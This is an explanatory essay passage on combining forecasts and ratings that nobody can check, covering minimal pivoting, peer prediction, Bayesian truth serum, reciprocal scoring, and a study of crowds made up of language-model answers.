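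In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments, two with real-world forecasts, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the simple average. The size of the benefit depends on the question. Palley and Soll found that when people forecast the behaviour of biased coins, pivoting helped most if the coin was close to fair, and less if it nearly always landed the same way.

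If the viewers have no evidence except the video, their estimates and their guesses will be about the same, and the correction will do nothing. The correction does harm when the viewers' private experience is misleading. Suppose the truth is 40 hours, as the company says, but the viewers' experience suggests 60. Their average estimate is 50 and their average guess is 45, so minimal pivoting raises the estimate to 55 and the error from 10 hours to 15.

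### Paying for honest answers

Raters who understand the rule for surprisingly popular answers can manipulate it. Suppose 30 of the viewers who said yes admire the company and predict that 20% will say yes, when they expect 80%. The average prediction falls from 75% to 57%. The 60% vote for yes is now higher than predicted, so the verdict changes from no to yes.

Peer prediction methods are designed to reward raters for honesty, even though nobody can check the answers. The aim is an *equilibrium* in which everyone is honest, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to lie.

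The simplest scheme pays a viewer £1 if her answer matches that of another viewer chosen at random. Suppose, as in the cascade example, that the AI system is equally likely to be capable or not, and that each viewer privately gives it a small job, which goes well 70% of the time if it is capable and 30% if it isn't. If a viewer's trial went well, there is a 58% chance that the other viewer's did too. If everyone else is honest, she earns 58p on average by saying yes and 42p by saying no. But all viewers saying yes whatever happens is a second equilibrium, where each earns the full £1 and the answers reveal nothing about the system.

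Matching also discourages unusual answers. If only 10% of systems are capable and one viewer's trial goes well, the other viewer's has just a 38% chance of going well too. The first viewer would earn more by saying no, even if everyone else were honest. The organiser can correct this by paying more for a match on a rare answer. Here 34% of trials go well, so the payment for a match could be £1/0.34 = £2.94 on yes and £1/0.66 = £1.52 on no. A viewer whose trial went well now expects £1.12 for an honest yes and 94p for a false no. A viewer whose trial went badly expects £1.03 for an honest no and 94p for a false yes.

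If the organiser estimates how common each answer is from the viewers' answers to many videos, always saying yes pays £1 per video, while honest viewers earn £1.06 on average. But viewers can earn more by all following any visible cue unrelated to the truth. If half the videos have music and everyone says yes to exactly those, every pair matches and each match pays £2. This can happen without a conspiracy, because people who all judge by how polished a video looks will also match one another. They may earn more than people who examine the systems carefully and sometimes disagree.

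Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, which he proposed in 2004, instead builds the payment on surprise. One part of a rater's score rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The other part is

ln(share of raters who gave her answer / share that raters predicted),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. The table shows what viewers can expect from this part of the score in the earlier example, where 90% of a large audience says yes to a capable system and 60% to an incapable one.

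| Viewer | Expected score for yes | Expected score for no |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing wrong | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| Noticed a problem | −0.13 | +0.19 |

Both kinds of viewer do best by being honest, as long as the others are too. A viewer who noticed a problem takes this as a sign that others did too, and so expects more people to say no than the average prediction suggests. But the scheme also has an equilibrium in which the answers contain no information about the truth. If all viewers answer by tossing a coin and predict a 50% vote for yes, both answers are exactly as common as predicted, and nobody gains by being honest alone.

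### Predicting another group's forecasts

The same difficulty affects long-range forecasts, including estimates of extinction risk, which nobody can score. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. For example, an organiser could split a panel in two and score each half by how close it comes to the other's median. Karger and colleagues first tested the idea on questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

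*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends having top forecasters predict each other's judgements on topics that are hard to score in the ordinary way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could work. If forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to converge on.

However, the method rewards people for leaving out what only they know. In the programming example, the viewers' own estimates averaged 30 hours, the company's figure was 40 and the truth was 20. If the organiser pays them to predict another group's average, they will answer 35, which is further from the truth. Palley and Soll's correction instead moves the estimate away from what people expect others to say.

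If the other group is paid in the same way, each group must predict the other's predictions. With each round of this reasoning, the best answer rises, first to 37.5, then to 38.75, and with enough rounds to 40, which is the company's own figure and reflects none of the raters' private experience. Real forecasters probably don't reason this far, which may be why the method did well in the experiment. It should also do well where most of the evidence is public.

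For disputed risks, the choice of target group may largely decide the result. In the tournament on existential risk, an expert who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3%, but was paid for predicting the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, would have had reason to answer 0.38%. An organiser can reduce this problem by paying the target group for accuracy on questions that will resolve, and by recording everyone's own estimate separately. But paying for accuracy works only if the target group's skill carries over to the questions that won't resolve.

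### Crowds made of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so it is tempting to use them as the crowd. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five models for their answers, their confidence and how they thought other language models would answer. They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- the majority vote
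- the single most confident answer
- a vote weighted by confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expected an answer to be
- the surprisingly popular answer

None of the five consistently beat a single answer. In the table, each crowd is 25 answers from one model, and the ranges run from the worst model to the best.

| Yes-or-no questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
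|---|---|---|---|
| 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
| 100 from BoolQ (facts) | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| 100 from Com2Sense (common sense) | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |
| 100 forecasts of events after the models' training | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |

The poor results for crowds on Com2Sense call for some caution. For three of the four models tested on it, the majority answer scored 23 to 24 points below the single answers. A majority can do that badly only if the model is right slightly less than half the time on many questions. Similar drops in three different models may come from a fault in how the researchers processed the data. The other three datasets support the main finding without Com2Sense.

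Pooling all five models, with 125 answers to each question, didn't help consistently either. When several models got a question on a mathematics test wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings had no right answers, so shared knowledge can't explain any agreement between models. Some pairs still agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The score allows for a shared preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted to the same strings in similar ways.

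On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time. With only 35 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 90%, but even the lower end is well above chance. An appendix to the paper states that the rule brought large gains on these questions, which contradicts both the main text and the results for the individual models.

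The way the questions were chosen helps explain the reversal. Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions only after leading models had failed to answer them, so models tend to be wrong on them. When there are only two possible answers, reversing the models' answer is therefore usually right. Reversing an individual model's majority vote would have been right on 71% to 91% of the same questions. An organiser couldn't use this, because she wouldn't know in advance which questions mislead the models. On the other three sets, reversing the surprisingly popular answer did no better than chance.

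Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, agreement, confidence and predicted popularity can't replace an outside check. Their results support this for the crowds they tested, all open models from three families. Newer or more varied models might do better. All the questions had two possible answers, so the experiment doesn't cover open-ended work. None of the five rules estimated how reliable each model was, so the results don't cover methods that do, such as Dawid and Skene's.

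The experiment also leaves the question open for human crowds. In the example where 60% of viewers wrongly say yes, the surprisingly popular rule still works because the other 40% noticed something and know that many people would miss it. Twenty-five answers from one model all draw on the same training, so they are unlikely to contain such an informed minority. A human crowd can include a programmer who has seen a similar trick before, and Prelec and colleagues' results on state capitals show that the rule can make use of what such people know. Human crowds will lose some of this advantage if viewers ask a chatbot before they vote.
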